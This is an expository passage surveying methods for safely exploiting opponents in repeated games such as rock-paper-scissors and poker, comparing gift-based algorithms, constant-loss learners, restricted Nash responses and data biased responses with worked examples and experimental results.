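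The other two main algorithms accumulate gifts before they start exploiting. Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible (BEFEWP) uses the equilibrium strategy that does best against the model until k covers the exploitability of a full best response. Best Equilibrium Followed by Full Exploitation (BEFFE) waits until k would cover a best response in every remaining game. In the example, BEFEWP plays the same way as RWYWE, because one gift is enough to cover one game of pure paper. BEFFE starts exploiting much later. If 2% of the opponent's moves were gifts, it would start with about 20 games left in a 1,000-game match.

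Waiting helps when the model needs time to become accurate, because a player who uses gifts early may use them on a wrong guess. But Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) observe in *Best of Both Worlds* that Ganzfried and Sandholm don't prove how much their algorithms will win. The opponent may give few gifts, or the player may waste them by relying on a bad model.

### Gifts in poker

Gifts are common in poker, but they can be hard to see. Kuhn poker is played with three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and either player may then bet one more chip. The other must then match the bet or fold. Someone who calls a bet with the jack cannot win, so the call gives away a chip. The players then show their cards, so the mistake is visible. Someone who folds the king to a bet gives away three chips, by losing one instead of winning two. But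 the king stays hidden, so the fold looks like a sensible fold with the jack. A player who wants to stay safe can count only the smallest gift that fits what both sides have seen.

The algorithms also need an exact equilibrium strategy. Jeary and Turrini point out that nobody can compute one for a game as large as no-limit Texas hold'em, so programs solve a simplified version and translate the result back. The translated strategy is somewhat exploitable, so it doesn't guarantee the player the game value. Jeary and Turrini adapt the algorithms by measuring gifts against the translated strategy's worst-case value, which is lower than the game value.

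### Losing at most a constant

A player who risks nothing can't exploit an opponent who plays too much rock but never gives a gift. Müller and colleagues show that the player needs to risk very little to exploit this opponent, and that the amount doesn't have to grow with the length of the match.

Their method starts from a comparator σ_c, a strategy the player wants to do at least almost as well as. Regret measures how much more another strategy σ would have earned against the same moves by the opponent:

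R(σ) = Σₜ E[u(σ, bₜ) − u(σₜ, bₜ)]

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the comparator plays every action with probability at least δ, the method guarantees R(σ_c) ≤ 1, so the player never expects to end up more than one point behind the comparator. It also guarantees that regret relative to the best fixed strategy in hindsight is at most of order √T/δ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

In rock-paper-scissors, payoffs run from −1 to 1, so the first limit becomes two points. With the equilibrium mix as comparator, the player expects to lose at most two points in total, however long the match lasts. The second guarantee means the player eventually exploits a weak opponent. Always playing paper against the 50/25/25 opponent earns 0.25T points in T games. The player's shortfall from that total grows only like √T, so in a long enough match the player earns nearly all of those points.

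The player gets both guarantees by mixing the comparator with a free learner, an algorithm that adjusts its strategy to whatever has been working:

σₜ = α · (free learner's strategy) + (1 − α) · σ_c

1. Start with α = 1/R₀, where R₀ is a known limit on the free learner's regret.
2. After each game, estimate what every action would have earned. The player sees only the payoff of the action they chose, so they divide that payoff by the probability of choosing it. Actions that come up rarely count for more when they do, and the estimates are right on average.
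3. When some strategy leads the comparator by more than 2R₀ on these estimates, double α and restart the free learner.
4. Stop doubling when α reaches 1.

In the first stage, the free learner can put the player at most α · R₀ = 1 point behind the comparator. The stage ends only when the free learner is at least R₀ ahead of the comparator, which puts the player at least one point ahead. In the second stage, the player risks two points and gains at least two by the time it ends. In the third, the player risks four and gains at least four. After three stages, the player has gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 points and risks 8 in the fourth. The possible loss in each stage is at most one point more than the gains so far.

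Müller and colleagues can exploit opponents in a game where Ganzfried and Sandholm's argument rules out safe exploitation. They can do this because they let the player risk one or two points. The player can build on that small stake, whereas one who may not lose even a fraction of a point can't start exploiting at all.

Safe Policy Selection could also have a constant limit, for example with f(t) = 1/2ᵗ, where the top-ups never total more than one point. But a player using Safe Policy Selection risks the whole allowance in each game, so one bad result can reduce it to the latest top-up. With top-ups shrinking that fast, the allowance may never recover. Müller and colleagues' player raises the stake only after gains that cover it, which is why they can prove that this produces the winnings.

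### What the constant depends on

The comparator has to play every action sometimes because a player learns about an action only by trying it. If the comparator never plays scissors, a player who stays close to it learns almost nothing about scissors, and experimenting loses more than the constant allows. Müller and colleagues cite a proof by Tor Lattimore that a player cannot have both guarantees when the comparator always plays a single action. They also show that, for some comparators, any method with a constant limit has worst-case regret of order at least √(T/δ). The more rarely the comparator plays an action, the longer a player takes to find out whether it's worth playing more often.

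This condition matters less in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who sees the opponent's move can work out what all three moves would have earned. For such games, an older method called Phased Aggression already kept the loss constant. In poker, a player doesn't see what would have happened after a different bet. If the equilibrium never uses some action, Müller and colleagues leave that action out and run their method on the rest. The limit on losses still holds, but the player gives up any profit that depends on the missing action.

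The constant also makes exploitation slow. For 1,000 games of rock-paper-scissors, the theorem's formulas give an R₀ of about 141, so the free learner starts with a weight of 0.7%. Against the 50/25/25 opponent, paper would need around 2,250 games to build the lead that triggers the first doubling, so the match would end before the player had really begun to exploit the opponent. In a match of a million games, the player would take more than 900,000 to reach full exploitation.

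The method did better in the researchers' own tests on Kuhn poker, where it began to exploit some opponents within 1,000 rounds. They compared it with an equilibrium player and an ordinary learning algorithm, repeating each match five times. One opponent played the equilibrium but always bet with the jack. The equilibrium player won nothing from this opponent, so a cautious player relying on gifts to that equilibrium strategy would have had no winnings to risk. The ordinary learner lost money at first and then started to win. The new method matched the equilibrium player until it began to win, and then won at close to the best possible rate. Against an opponent who played randomly a fifth of the time, it did only slightly better than the equilibrium player. These are small tests on a very small game, but they show a profit that neither gifts nor equilibrium play would have produced.

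### Three guarantees side by side

| | Most the player can expect to lose, relative to the game value | Guaranteed winnings | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Policy Selection (McCracken and Bowling) | Grows like log T; 7.5 points in 1,000 games of rock-paper-scissors | None | The player knows the payoffs and sees the opponent's moves |
| Gift algorithms (Ganzfried and Sandholm) | Nothing | None | The opponent gives gifts, and the player knows an exact equilibrium |
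| Constant loss (Müller and colleagues) | A constant; 2 points in rock-paper-scissors | Grow in proportion to T if one fixed strategy would beat the opponent's moves at a steady rate | The comparator plays every available action |

The last row assumes a symmetric game with the equilibrium as the comparator. The guarantee of winnings applies to opponents who don't react to the player. An opponent who notices they are losing and adapts can stop the player from winning more, but the limit on the player's losses still holds.

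For rock-paper-scissors, the differences in the second column are small compared with ordinary luck. Over 1,000 games, an equilibrium player's score typically swings by about 26 points either way, so a match that long isn't enough to tell whether a player was risking nothing, 2 points or 7.5. In practice, the better choice depends more on how quickly the method starts winning. Safe Policy Selection has the best evidence of the three for winning early, though it doesn't guarantee winnings.

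All three methods let a player risk earlier gains. A player who is 50 points ahead can risk a point by playing pure paper in the next game, because losing it would still leave the total above the floor. This makes sense for points or money, but on the cliff path no amount of time saved makes up for a fall. McCracken and Bowling also warn that their guarantee fails when an action affects the player's later situation as well as the immediate payoff, as it does in driving.

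Limiting the expected loss in each game separately means the player doesn't rely on past gains to cover new risks, but small losses can still add up. Li and Huang set a limit of 0.15 chips per hand in a simplified form of poker. Over the 800 hands of one of their matches, an opponent who found the player's weakness at the start could win up to 120 chips on average.

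## How much protection does a given gain cost?

A player who caps the exploitability of every strategy they use, as Li and Huang do, has to decide how high to set the cap. That depends on how much more a looser cap would let them win. For each cap ε, the frontier gives the most that any ε-safe strategy can earn above the game value against the modelled opponent τ̂:

g(ε) = max_{σ ∈ SAFE(ε)} u(σ, τ̂) − v

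A strategy that reaches this maximum is an ε-safe best response. A player below the frontier could switch to a strategy that wins more and has the same worst case.

### The frontier in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose again that the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Let R, P and S be the player's probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors. Against this opponent, rock breaks even on average, paper earns 0.25 and scissors loses 0.25, so the player gains an average of (P − S)/4 per game.

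An opponent who always plays scissors wins P − R per game from the player, and one who always plays paper wins R − S. To stay within the cap, the player must keep both differences to at most ε. Adding them gives P − S ≤ 2ε, so the gain can't exceed ε/2. The player reaches that limit by leaving rock at one third and moving a probability of ε from scissors to paper.

At ε = 1/3 the player has no probability left on scissors, so any further increase in paper has to come from rock. This is a much worse trade-off, because rock is the player's defence against scissors. Each percentage point moved from rock to paper adds half as much gain as before and twice as much exploitability. For ε above 1/3, the best possible gain is (1 + ε)/8.

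A simpler way to limit risk is to toss a biased coin before each game, playing the best response on heads and the equilibrium mix on tails. If heads has probability ε, the exploitability is ε and the gain is only ε/4.

| Exploitability | Best mix (rock/paper/scissors) | Gain of best mix | Gain of coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33/33/33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 33/43/23 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.33 | 33/67/0 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
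| 0.50 | 25/75/0 | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
| 1.00 | 0/100/0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The coin flip does worse because it adds paper by reducing rock and scissors equally, when at first the player should reduce only scissors.

The demonstrator's 30/40/30 mix is a coin flip of this sort, with a 10% chance of heads. The 33/43/23 mix doubles the demonstrator's gain with the same worst case. A learner could also keep the demonstrator's gain and halve the exploitability to 0.05.

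So a learner can begin to outperform this demonstrator without giving up any protection, but further gains make the learner more exploitable. Raising the gain from 0.05 to 0.167 adds 0.23 to its exploitability. Raising it from 0.167 to 0.25, by always playing paper, adds another 0.67, so the last third of the gain accounts for two thirds of the exploitability.

### Why the curve can't sag

Suppose a player tosses a coin to choose between two strategies on the frontier. The gain is the average of the two strategies' gains. The exploitability is at most the average of their exploitabilities, because the opponent must choose how to play before seeing the coin, and the choice that hurts one strategy most may not hurt the other as much. So the frontier is concave, meaning it never falls below a straight line between two of its points, and each additional unit of exploitability adds at most as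 much gain as the one before.

Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, applies this mixing argument to a different quantity, how often a poker player can safely reach a situation worth observing. The resulting frontier is concave and made of straight pieces, like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

The argument applies to every two-player zero-sum game, so a concave frontier is not in itself an experimental finding, and even a straight line counts as concave. Experiments can measure how sharply the frontier bends, and therefore whether giving up a little gain adds a little protection or a lot.

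### The restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues considered it infeasible to compute ε-safe best responses directly in even moderately large games. Their alternative, the restricted Nash response, starts from a plausible situation in poker. A player has a model of an opponent's old program and is about to face a new version. The player expects the new version to play 75% of hands as the old one did, and wants protection against any strategy in the other 25%.

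The method turns this into a modified game:

1. Make two copies of the original game. In the model copy, the opponent has to follow the model τ̂. In the free copy, the opponent can play any strategy.
2. Before each hand, a hidden chance move selects the model copy with probability p and the free copy with probability 1 − p. The opponent sees the result but the player does not.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of the combined game. The player's half of it is the p-restricted Nash response to τ̂.

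The chance move has to stay hidden from the player. Otherwise the player would use a best response in the model copy and an equilibrium strategy in the free copy, and would face no trade-off. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, describe how this merges the player's information sets. An information set is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart, and here each group contains situations from both copies. The player therefore has to use one strategy for both:

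σ_p = argmax_σ [ p · u(σ, τ̂) + (1 − p) · min_τ u(σ, τ) ]

This is an equilibrium strategy of the original game when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

### Why the response lies on the frontier

Johanson and colleagues prove that for any p above 0, the restricted Nash response is an ε-safe best response, where ε is the response's exploitability.

Start with the free copy. The opponent's choices there affect only what happens there, so the opponent does as much damage to σ_p as possible. The player gets v − ε in that copy, and overall gets:

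p · u(σ_p, τ̂) + (1 − p)(v − ε)

Now let the player switch to any other strategy σ whose exploitability is at most ε, while the opponent carries on as before. No opponent can push σ below v − ε, so in the combined game σ earns at least:

p · u(σ, τ̂) + (1 − p)(v − ε)

But σ_p and this combined opponent form an equilibrium, so σ_p is a best response to it, and the first expression is at least as large as the second. The terms with (1 − p) cancel, leaving u(σ_p, τ̂) ≥ u(σ, τ̂). So no strategy at least as safe as σ_p earns more against the model.

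Any program that can find an equilibrium can find a point on the frontier by solving a different game. The proof doesn't require choosing ε in advance or searching through the safe strategies.

### What p means

Leaving out the game value, which is the same for every strategy, the player in the modified game is maximising

p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability

So the player accepts another unit of exploitability only if it brings at least (1 − p)/p units of gain. This minimum is 1 when p is 0.5, one third when p is 0.75, and 1/99 when p is 0.99.

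On the rock-paper-scissors frontier, each unit of exploitability adds half a unit of gain up to ε = 1/3 and an eighth of a unit after that. The gain needed to offset a unit of exploitability falls to one half at p = 2/3 and to one eighth at p = 8/9, so the response has only three forms, apart from ties at those two values. The table shows the player's score in the modified game, with the best in each column in bold.

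| Strategy | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Two-thirds paper, one-third rock | −0.083 | **0.042** | 0.142 |
| Always paper | −0.375 | −0.063 | **0.188** |

For someone who is 60% sure of the model (p = 0.6), the response is plain equilibrium play, because the free opponent can cancel out the model's lean towards rock. At p = 0.5, the free opponent does this by playing rock one time in six and splitting the rest equally between paper and scissors. Across both copies of the opponent, the player then meets each move exactly a third of the time and has nothing to exploit. At p = 2/3, the free opponent has to give up rock altogether to keep this balance, and above that they can no longer fully cancel out the lean.

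The free opponent knows what the player is trying to do, so it generally doesn't play the original game's equilibrium, as Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) point out in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*. Assuming that it does, and playing a best response to a blend of that equilibrium and the model, fails badly in rock-paper-scissors. The blend still contains more rock than paper or scissors, so the best response to it is to play paper every time, however small p is.

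The theorem shows that every restricted response lies on the frontier. Because the frontier is concave, every point on it is also a restricted response for some p. At each point, some straight line touches the curve without crossing it, and the slope of that line gives p. The only difficulty is that one value of p can fit a whole straight piece of the frontier. In the example, p = 2/3 fits every point from ε = 0 to ε = 1/3, and a solver could return any of them. A player who wants exactly 0.10 can randomise between the two ends of the piece, playing the equilibrium mix 70% of the time and the 33/67/0 mix 30%, which produces the 33/43/23 mix in the first table. Randomising loses nothing when the two mixes are neighbouring corners of the frontier, but it loses a lot when they are the frontier's two extremes.

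Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, derive a simple bound from p:

exploitability ≤ gain × p/(1 − p)

The bound holds because the player could score at least zero in the modified game by playing an equilibrium strategy, so the restricted response must score at least zero too. At p = 0.5, the player never risks more than they stand to win from the modelled opponent. The 33/67/0 mix meets the bound exactly at p = 2/3, with an exploitability of 1/3 and a gain of 1/6.

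### Learning a poker program's habits by counting

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bets have a fixed size. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four betting rounds. The researchers measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, or mb/h. A player who always folds loses 750 mb/h. A player who is 10 mb/h better than another would need over a million hands to be 95% sure of finishing ahead.

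The game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, too many to compute an exact best response in 2007. The researchers therefore used an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that merges similar situations. It sorted hands into five groups by strength in each round, which left about 6.5 billion states.

They first needed a model of each opponent and a pure counter-strategy to compare with. A method they call frequentist best response supplied both:

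1. Record the target program playing a million or more hands, with all cards visible, even those of players who fold.
2. Assign each of its decisions to an information set in the abstraction, and count how often it folds, calls and raises there. These frequencies are the model. Where there are no observations, assume that the target calls.
3. Compute the best response to the model within the abstraction.

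Johanson (2007), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, reports that the best training partner was a simple program that never folds and otherwise calls or raises with equal probability, because this takes the target into many different situations. Hands in which the target played itself were of little use, even in large numbers. Ten thousand hands were enough to beat one very weak program, while a counter-strategy to a strong one needed 600,000 just to break even.

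The researchers computed the restricted responses with counterfactual regret minimisation, which plays strategies against each other repeatedly and shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more. The opponent combines a fixed strategy that follows the model, weighted by p, with a strategy that learns, weighted by 1 − p, and the player adapts to this mixture. Each response took less than a day to compute on an ordinary processor of the time. For each target, they tried different values of p until the exploitability, measured within the abstraction, was close to 100 mb/h.

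### Seven targets

The targets were seven poker programs. PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 had together won a computer poker competition in 2006. S1239, S1399 and S2298 played close to equilibrium. A60 and A80 were very weak, failed attempts at exploitative play. Each counter-strategy played all seven, along with CFR5, a near-equilibrium player built with the same abstraction. The table gives winnings in mb/h.

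| Target | CFR5 against target | Pure counter-strategy against target | Restricted response against target | Pure, average over all eight | Restricted, average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |
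| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54 |

CFR5 averaged 56 mb/h. The pure counter-strategies beat their targets, sometimes by enormous amounts, but usually lost to the other programs. The one built for A60 lost 701 mb/h to A80, almost as much as it would have by folding every hand. A60 is so weak that the counter-strategy built to beat it wins 2,170 mb/h, yet A60 beat all six pure counter-strategies built for other programs.

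The restricted responses kept most of the winnings from PsOpti4 and PsOpti6, and nearly all of those from the three S programs. They gave up about three quarters of the winnings from A60 and A80, but still won six or seven times as much from them as CFR5 did. Their worst result in any pairing was a loss of 45 mb/h.

The averages overstate how well the specialized strategies do against other opponents, because each includes a match against the strategy's own target. Without those matches, the pure counter-strategies average between −472 and −2 mb/h, and the restricted responses between 7 and 57. CFR5 did better than each restricted response against the same seven opponents, by between 2 and 47 mb/h. A player who prepares a restricted response for one opponent and meets another should therefore expect to do somewhat worse than with equilibrium play.

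Whether the preparation is worthwhile depends on how likely the target is to appear. Suppose a player has prepared for PsOpti4 but may meet any of the other seven instead, each with equal probability. The pure counter-strategy is a better choice than CFR5 only if the chance of meeting PsOpti4 is above 69%. For the restricted response, the threshold is 31%. For A60, where there is much more to win, the thresholds are 20% and 8%.

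The restricted responses also worked better when the opponent changed slightly. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differ only in how long it ran. The pure counter-strategy to S1399 won 75 mb/h from S1239, compared with 106 for S1239's own counter-strategy. The restricted response to S1399 won 105, compared with 111 for S1239's own restricted response. Johanson and colleagues explain that a restricted response has to concentrate on general weaknesses. This fits the way the method weighs risk, since exploiting a small quirk of one program rarely wins enough to justify the opening it creates.

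None of these matches measures a true worst case. The other programs were not trying to beat the counter-strategies, and the limit of 100 mb/h applies only to opponents who play within the abstraction. Opponents who can distinguish hands that the abstraction merges might win more.

### Opponents nobody had modelled

A player at a competition is unlikely to have a model of the exact program they will face. To test this situation, the researchers built one team of pure counter-strategies and one of restricted responses, both aimed at PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298. In each match of 1,000 hands, the UCB1 selection rule chose which team member played, favouring those that had done well so far but still occasionally trying the others. The researchers also played each match with the cards swapped to reduce the effect of luck.

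Both teams averaged more than CFR5 against the four modelled programs, and the pure team averaged the most. But all of the pure team's advantage came from A80. It did worse than CFR5 against the other three, even though it had the right counter-strategy for each. Johanson attributes this to the search for the right member, since the members are so brittle that the team loses heavily on hands spent trying a wrong one. The restricted team roughly matched CFR5 against those three and did better against A80.

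The other two opponents, Bluffbot and Monash, came from unrelated research groups, and none of the counter-strategies targeted them. The restricted team won more from both than CFR5 did. The pure team still won, but by the smallest margin of the three.

This is the study's best evidence that a restricted response can earn something extra against an unfamiliar opponent. It is encouraging but thin, because it comes from only two programs, both of which had finished behind the PsOpti pair in the 2006 competition. The result also depends on the selection rule, so a player who had to commit to a single restricted response might not have done as well.

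### How sharply the frontier bends

For PsOpti4 and A80, Johanson and colleagues also plotted winnings against the model as a function of exploitability, using many values of p. Both curves rise steeply at low exploitability, then flatten as exploitability reaches several thousand mb/h. At that end, the player's worst case is much worse than that of a player who always folds. Lowering p from 1 to 0.99 against PsOpti4, or to 0.95 against A80, removes much of the exploitability and reduces winnings only slightly. This is because, at p = 0.99, a player gives up only those gains that would add at least 99 mb/h of exploitability for each mb/h won.

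Frontiers in other games have a similar shape. Ponsen and colleagues traced them for a one-card poker game with 500 cards, a bidding card game, a dice-bluffing game and a pursuit game in the dark. With exact models, values of p between 0.5 and 0.8 increased winnings noticeably and exploitability only slightly. In all but the dice game, the trade-off changed dramatically between p values of 0.97 and 1.

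Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with 288 information sets, is small enough for exact calculation. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý used it to test a version of the restricted response that looks only a few moves ahead at a time. At p = 0.5, their bound allows the exploitability to equal the gain, but the actual exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. They also computed the most a player could win without any risk, by choosing the equilibrium strategy that earns most against the opponent. In poker this amount is more than zero because opponents give gifts, so the frontier starts higher than in rock-paper-scissors. Their method could still win more than twice this risk-free amount with an exploitability close to zero.

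Li and Huang found that the bend in the trade-off between gain and exploitability depends heavily on the opponent. Against one who called far too often, a response with p = 0.5 earned 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. But a player who kept exploitability within 0.15 chips per hand could win almost nothing from an opponent close to equilibrium play. Although the full best response to this opponent offered the smallest gain, it was the most exploitable strategy on their chart, at 3.01 chips per hand. When an opponent is nearly perfect, many actions are almost equally good, and a best response always picks whichever is slightly better.

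They also tested the coin flip directly. In matches against 24 opponents, one player tossed a fair coin to choose between equilibrium play and a best response to its current model. Another built its models the same way but used restricted responses, adjusting p to keep the exploitability within 0.15. The coin flipper won slightly more by the end of the matches, 0.227 chips per hand to 0.209. But its most exploitable strategy could have lost 2.04 chips per hand, almost 14 times the other player's maximum of 0.15.

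Li and Huang apply p separately at each decision instead of once per hand, as Ponsen and colleagues do in their hold'em tests, so the proof above doesn't cover those strategies directly. In smaller games, Ponsen and colleagues saw very little difference between the two versions.

There is good support for stopping short of a full best response, because the last part of the gain tends to require giving up by far the most protection per unit gained. There is weaker support for expecting a large gain at low risk against any particular opponent. That depends on how steeply gain rises with risk at the start of the frontier, and against a nearly sound opponent it may hardly rise at all.

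A player also needs an accurate model of the opponent to achieve the gain shown on the frontier. The curve for PsOpti4 climbs above 240 mb/h, but it measures winnings against the model. Against the program itself, the pure counter-strategy won 137 mb/h. A wrong model can lower a strategy's gain but not raise its exploitability, which depends only on the player's own strategy. Guo states as a theorem that if a player chooses only among strategies that meet a floor, the floor holds whatever model or data guided the choice. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who uses the 33/43/23 mix expects to gain 0.05 per game. If the opponent actually plays scissors 50% of the time and the other moves 25% each, the player loses 0.025 instead, which is well within the cap of 0.10, whereas a player who always chose paper would lose 0.25.

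## What happens when the model of the opponent is wrong?

A cap on exploitability limits how much a player can lose by relying on a wrong model. But if the player accepts extra exploitability and gains nothing from it, an equilibrium strategy would have been better. Johanson and Bowling (2009) found in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that this can happen with restricted Nash responses.

The researchers targeted a program for two-player limit hold'em that played too aggressively but was otherwise close to sound. It used an equilibrium strategy for a slightly different game, in which the winner of each hand receives 7% extra. No counter-strategy within the same abstraction could win more than 28 mb/h from it. They modelled the program by counting its actions in a million hands, with all cards visible. They then computed responses for nine values of p, the probability that the opponent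 must follow the model.

Responses with a higher p won more against the model but markedly less against the program itself, because they were exploiting errors that existed only in the model, which is known as overfitting. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the response both more exploitable and less profitable, and the response could do worse than equilibrium play.

Even a million hands in which the program played itself were again useless. The model assumes that the opponent calls wherever it has no observations. A response that profits from these imaginary calls may steer play towards the situations where the model is only a guess.

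### Trusting the model only where there are data

A single value of p expresses the same trust in every part of the model. But a player sees the opponent's first decision in almost every hand, and may see a particular late decision only a few times. Johanson and Bowling's alternative, the data biased response, sets the trust P(I) separately for each information set I. When the opponent reaches I, they have to follow the model τ̂ with probability P(I), and can otherwise play any strategy τ′:

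τ(I, a) = P(I) · τ̂(I, a) + (1 − P(I)) · τ′(I, a)

The data biased response is the player's strategy in the equilibrium of this modified game. Where there are no observations, P(I) is zero, so the player prepares for a worst-case opponent instead of assuming the opponent will call.

One of the rules they tried for setting the trust is

P(I) = n / (s + n)

where n is the number of times the player has seen the opponent act at I, and s is a constant. With s = 1, one observation gives a trust of 0.5 and nine give 0.9. A further setting can lower the trust everywhere, much as a lower p does.

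The rule has a Bayesian interpretation. A Bayesian player starts with a prior, a belief about the opponent before seeing any data. One common kind, the Dirichlet prior, works as if the player had already seen s imaginary actions at I. After n real actions, the player's estimate is an average of the real and imaginary actions, with a weight of n/(s + n) on the real ones. Johanson and Bowling suppose that the player has no basis for choosing a prior and lets a worst-case opponent choose the imaginary actions, which are the free part τ′ in the formula. So the data biased response is the strategy that does best under the least favourable prior worth at most s observations per information set.

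This protects the player against a bad prior, but much less against chance patterns in the data. Suppose an opponent's first twelve moves in rock-paper-scissors are six rocks, three papers and three scissors. The game has only one information set, so the data biased response is the same as a restricted response with p = n/(s + n). With s = 1, p is 12/13, which is above 8/9, the point at which the player switches to paper every time. But an opponent who chooses at random has a 53% chance of playing some move at least six times in twelve games. With s = 100, the player would need more than 800 games with the same frequencies before always playing paper.

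*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* allows for chance directly. A strategy τ stays in its set of possible opponents as long as it is close enough to the observed frequencies τ̂:

KL(τ̂ ‖ τ) ≤ [(k − 1) ln(N + 1) − ln δ] / N

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. k is the number of actions, N is the number of games observed, and δ is the largest accepted chance that the set misses the true strategy. If δ is 5% and the opponent keeps playing 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, the set includes uniformly random play until about game 240, so the player uses the equilibrium mix until then.

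In their poker tests, Johanson and Bowling compared four rules for setting the trust. The simplest jumped to the maximum trust after a single observation and still overfitted. This shows that small samples contributed to the problem, as did the assumption about calling. The three more demanding rules, including n/(1 + n), didn't overfit even at their highest setting. With only 100 or 1,000 observed hands, one of these rules gained very little but also added very little exploitability, as long as the maximum trust stayed below 1. It could even make some use of the self-play hands. The gains were only about 20 mb/h at most and came from a single opponent.

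### When more data doesn't correct the model

More observations don't always improve the model, even if the opponent never changes. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) examines a method that has done well in poker experiments. The player draws a few candidate strategies in advance, weights each by how well it explains the data, and uses the weighted average as the model. If the opponent's true strategy isn't a weighted average of the candidates, the model can never match it, however much data the player collects.

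The method can fail even when the plain average of the candidate models matches the opponent exactly. Suppose the opponent plays each move a third of the time, and the three candidates play rock, paper and scissors in the proportions 20/40/40, 60/30/10 and 20/30/50. The first candidate fits the data slightly better than the others, and its advantage multiplies with every game. If the three moves come up equally often, it has more than 99% of the weight after 300 games. The best response to 20/40/40 is to play scissors every time, so the player's exploitability rises from 0 to 1 with no increase in its average winnings.

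Ganzfried's own method searches all strategies instead of a few candidates. It converges to the opponent's true strategy if that strategy is fixed and the player's observations are enough to tell the possible strategies apart. In poker, the observations may not be enough, because a player who folds doesn't show their cards.

Suppose a player bets, and the opponent, who is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, either calls or folds. The cards are shown only after a call. Anyone who studies only the shown hands will conclude that the opponent never folds, no matter how many they study. Guo proves that, in general, such an estimate converges to how the opponent plays in the hands that are shown. As the sample grows, the margin of error shrinks around that estimate, and the resulting range becomes more likely to exclude how the opponent plays across all hands.

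The player can correct for this by counting how often the opponent calls and shows a strong hand, as a share of all hands. If that share is 45%, and the opponent holds a strong hand 50% of the time, then they call with 90% of their strong hands and fold the other 10%. This works only if neither player can fold later in the hand. Otherwise, the cards behind some calls stay hidden too. Guo's solution is a probe, a strategy that reaches the decision in question and then checks or calls until the cards are shown.

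Probing can mean calling when a sound player would fold, so Guo allows only probes that keep the worst-case payoff above a chosen floor. The safe observation capacity of a decision measures how often a player can steer play there without breaking that rule. The number of hands needed to estimate the opponent's behaviour to within a margin m is roughly proportional to

1 / (capacity × opponent's share × m²)

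The opponent's share is how often the opponent's own choices lead to the decision and continue past it without a fold. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many hands. If the player's usual strategy never reaches the decision, halving a small permitted loss doubles the number of hands needed.

Guo tested the method on the last two betting rounds of hold'em, using a million hands and a permitted loss of 0.5 chips per hand. The player used a fifth of the hands to look for unusual betting patterns and the rest for probes. Against an opponent who folds too often in the final round, the gain the player could guarantee from the data rose from 0.485 chips per hand with public actions alone to 0.692 with the method. The actual gain rose less, from 0.688 to 0.810, while the best strategy within the permitted loss would have gained 0.828. These gains are measured against the payoff that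 the player's usual strategy guarantees. Probing randomly chosen decisions guaranteed less than targeted probing, but actually won slightly more against the other two flawed opponents.

In another test, the opponent folded too many strong hands and too few weak ones, in proportions that left every public frequency unchanged, so no amount of public data could reveal the pattern. With probes, the player detected it in all 30 runs and raised no false alarms in 30 runs against a control. These estimates assume that the opponent doesn't react to the player, but the floor holds even if the opponent does.

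### Opponents who want to be modelled

An opponent who knows the player is building a model can supply misleading data on purpose. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money, then plays well and wins.

Suppose a cautious player uses the equilibrium mix for 200 games of rock-paper-scissors, then switches to the best response to the opponent's move counts. The opponent plays rock in all 200 games, which loses nothing on average against the equilibrium mix. The player then starts playing paper, and the opponent switches to scissors. Paper stays the best response to the counts until the opponent has played half as many scissors as rocks, so the opponent wins about 100 points. Waiting for more data increases the loss, to about 1,000 points if the player waits 2,000 games.

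Ahmadi and colleagues study learners whose play depends only on how often the opponent has taken each action. Their honest benchmark is a fixed mix of actions that the learner knows about. The deception bonus is how much more the opponent earns with the best sequence of actions than with the best fixed mix. In one example, a player repeatedly hides a coin heads up or tails up, and the learner either guesses which, with one point at stake, or declines to guess and collects a tiny reward. The hider can't earn anything with a fixed mix, but a hider who alternates between heads and tails wins about 500 points in 1,000 rounds. The learner declines when the counts are level, and when one side is ahead, it guesses that side and is wrong.

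The bonus can be zero, for example when the learner has one action that is best whatever the other player does. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best deceptive sequence, or even coming close to it, is NP-hard against a learner that plays the best response to the counts, so no known method does it efficiently in every large game. This gives the learner only limited protection, since the coin hider needed no computation.

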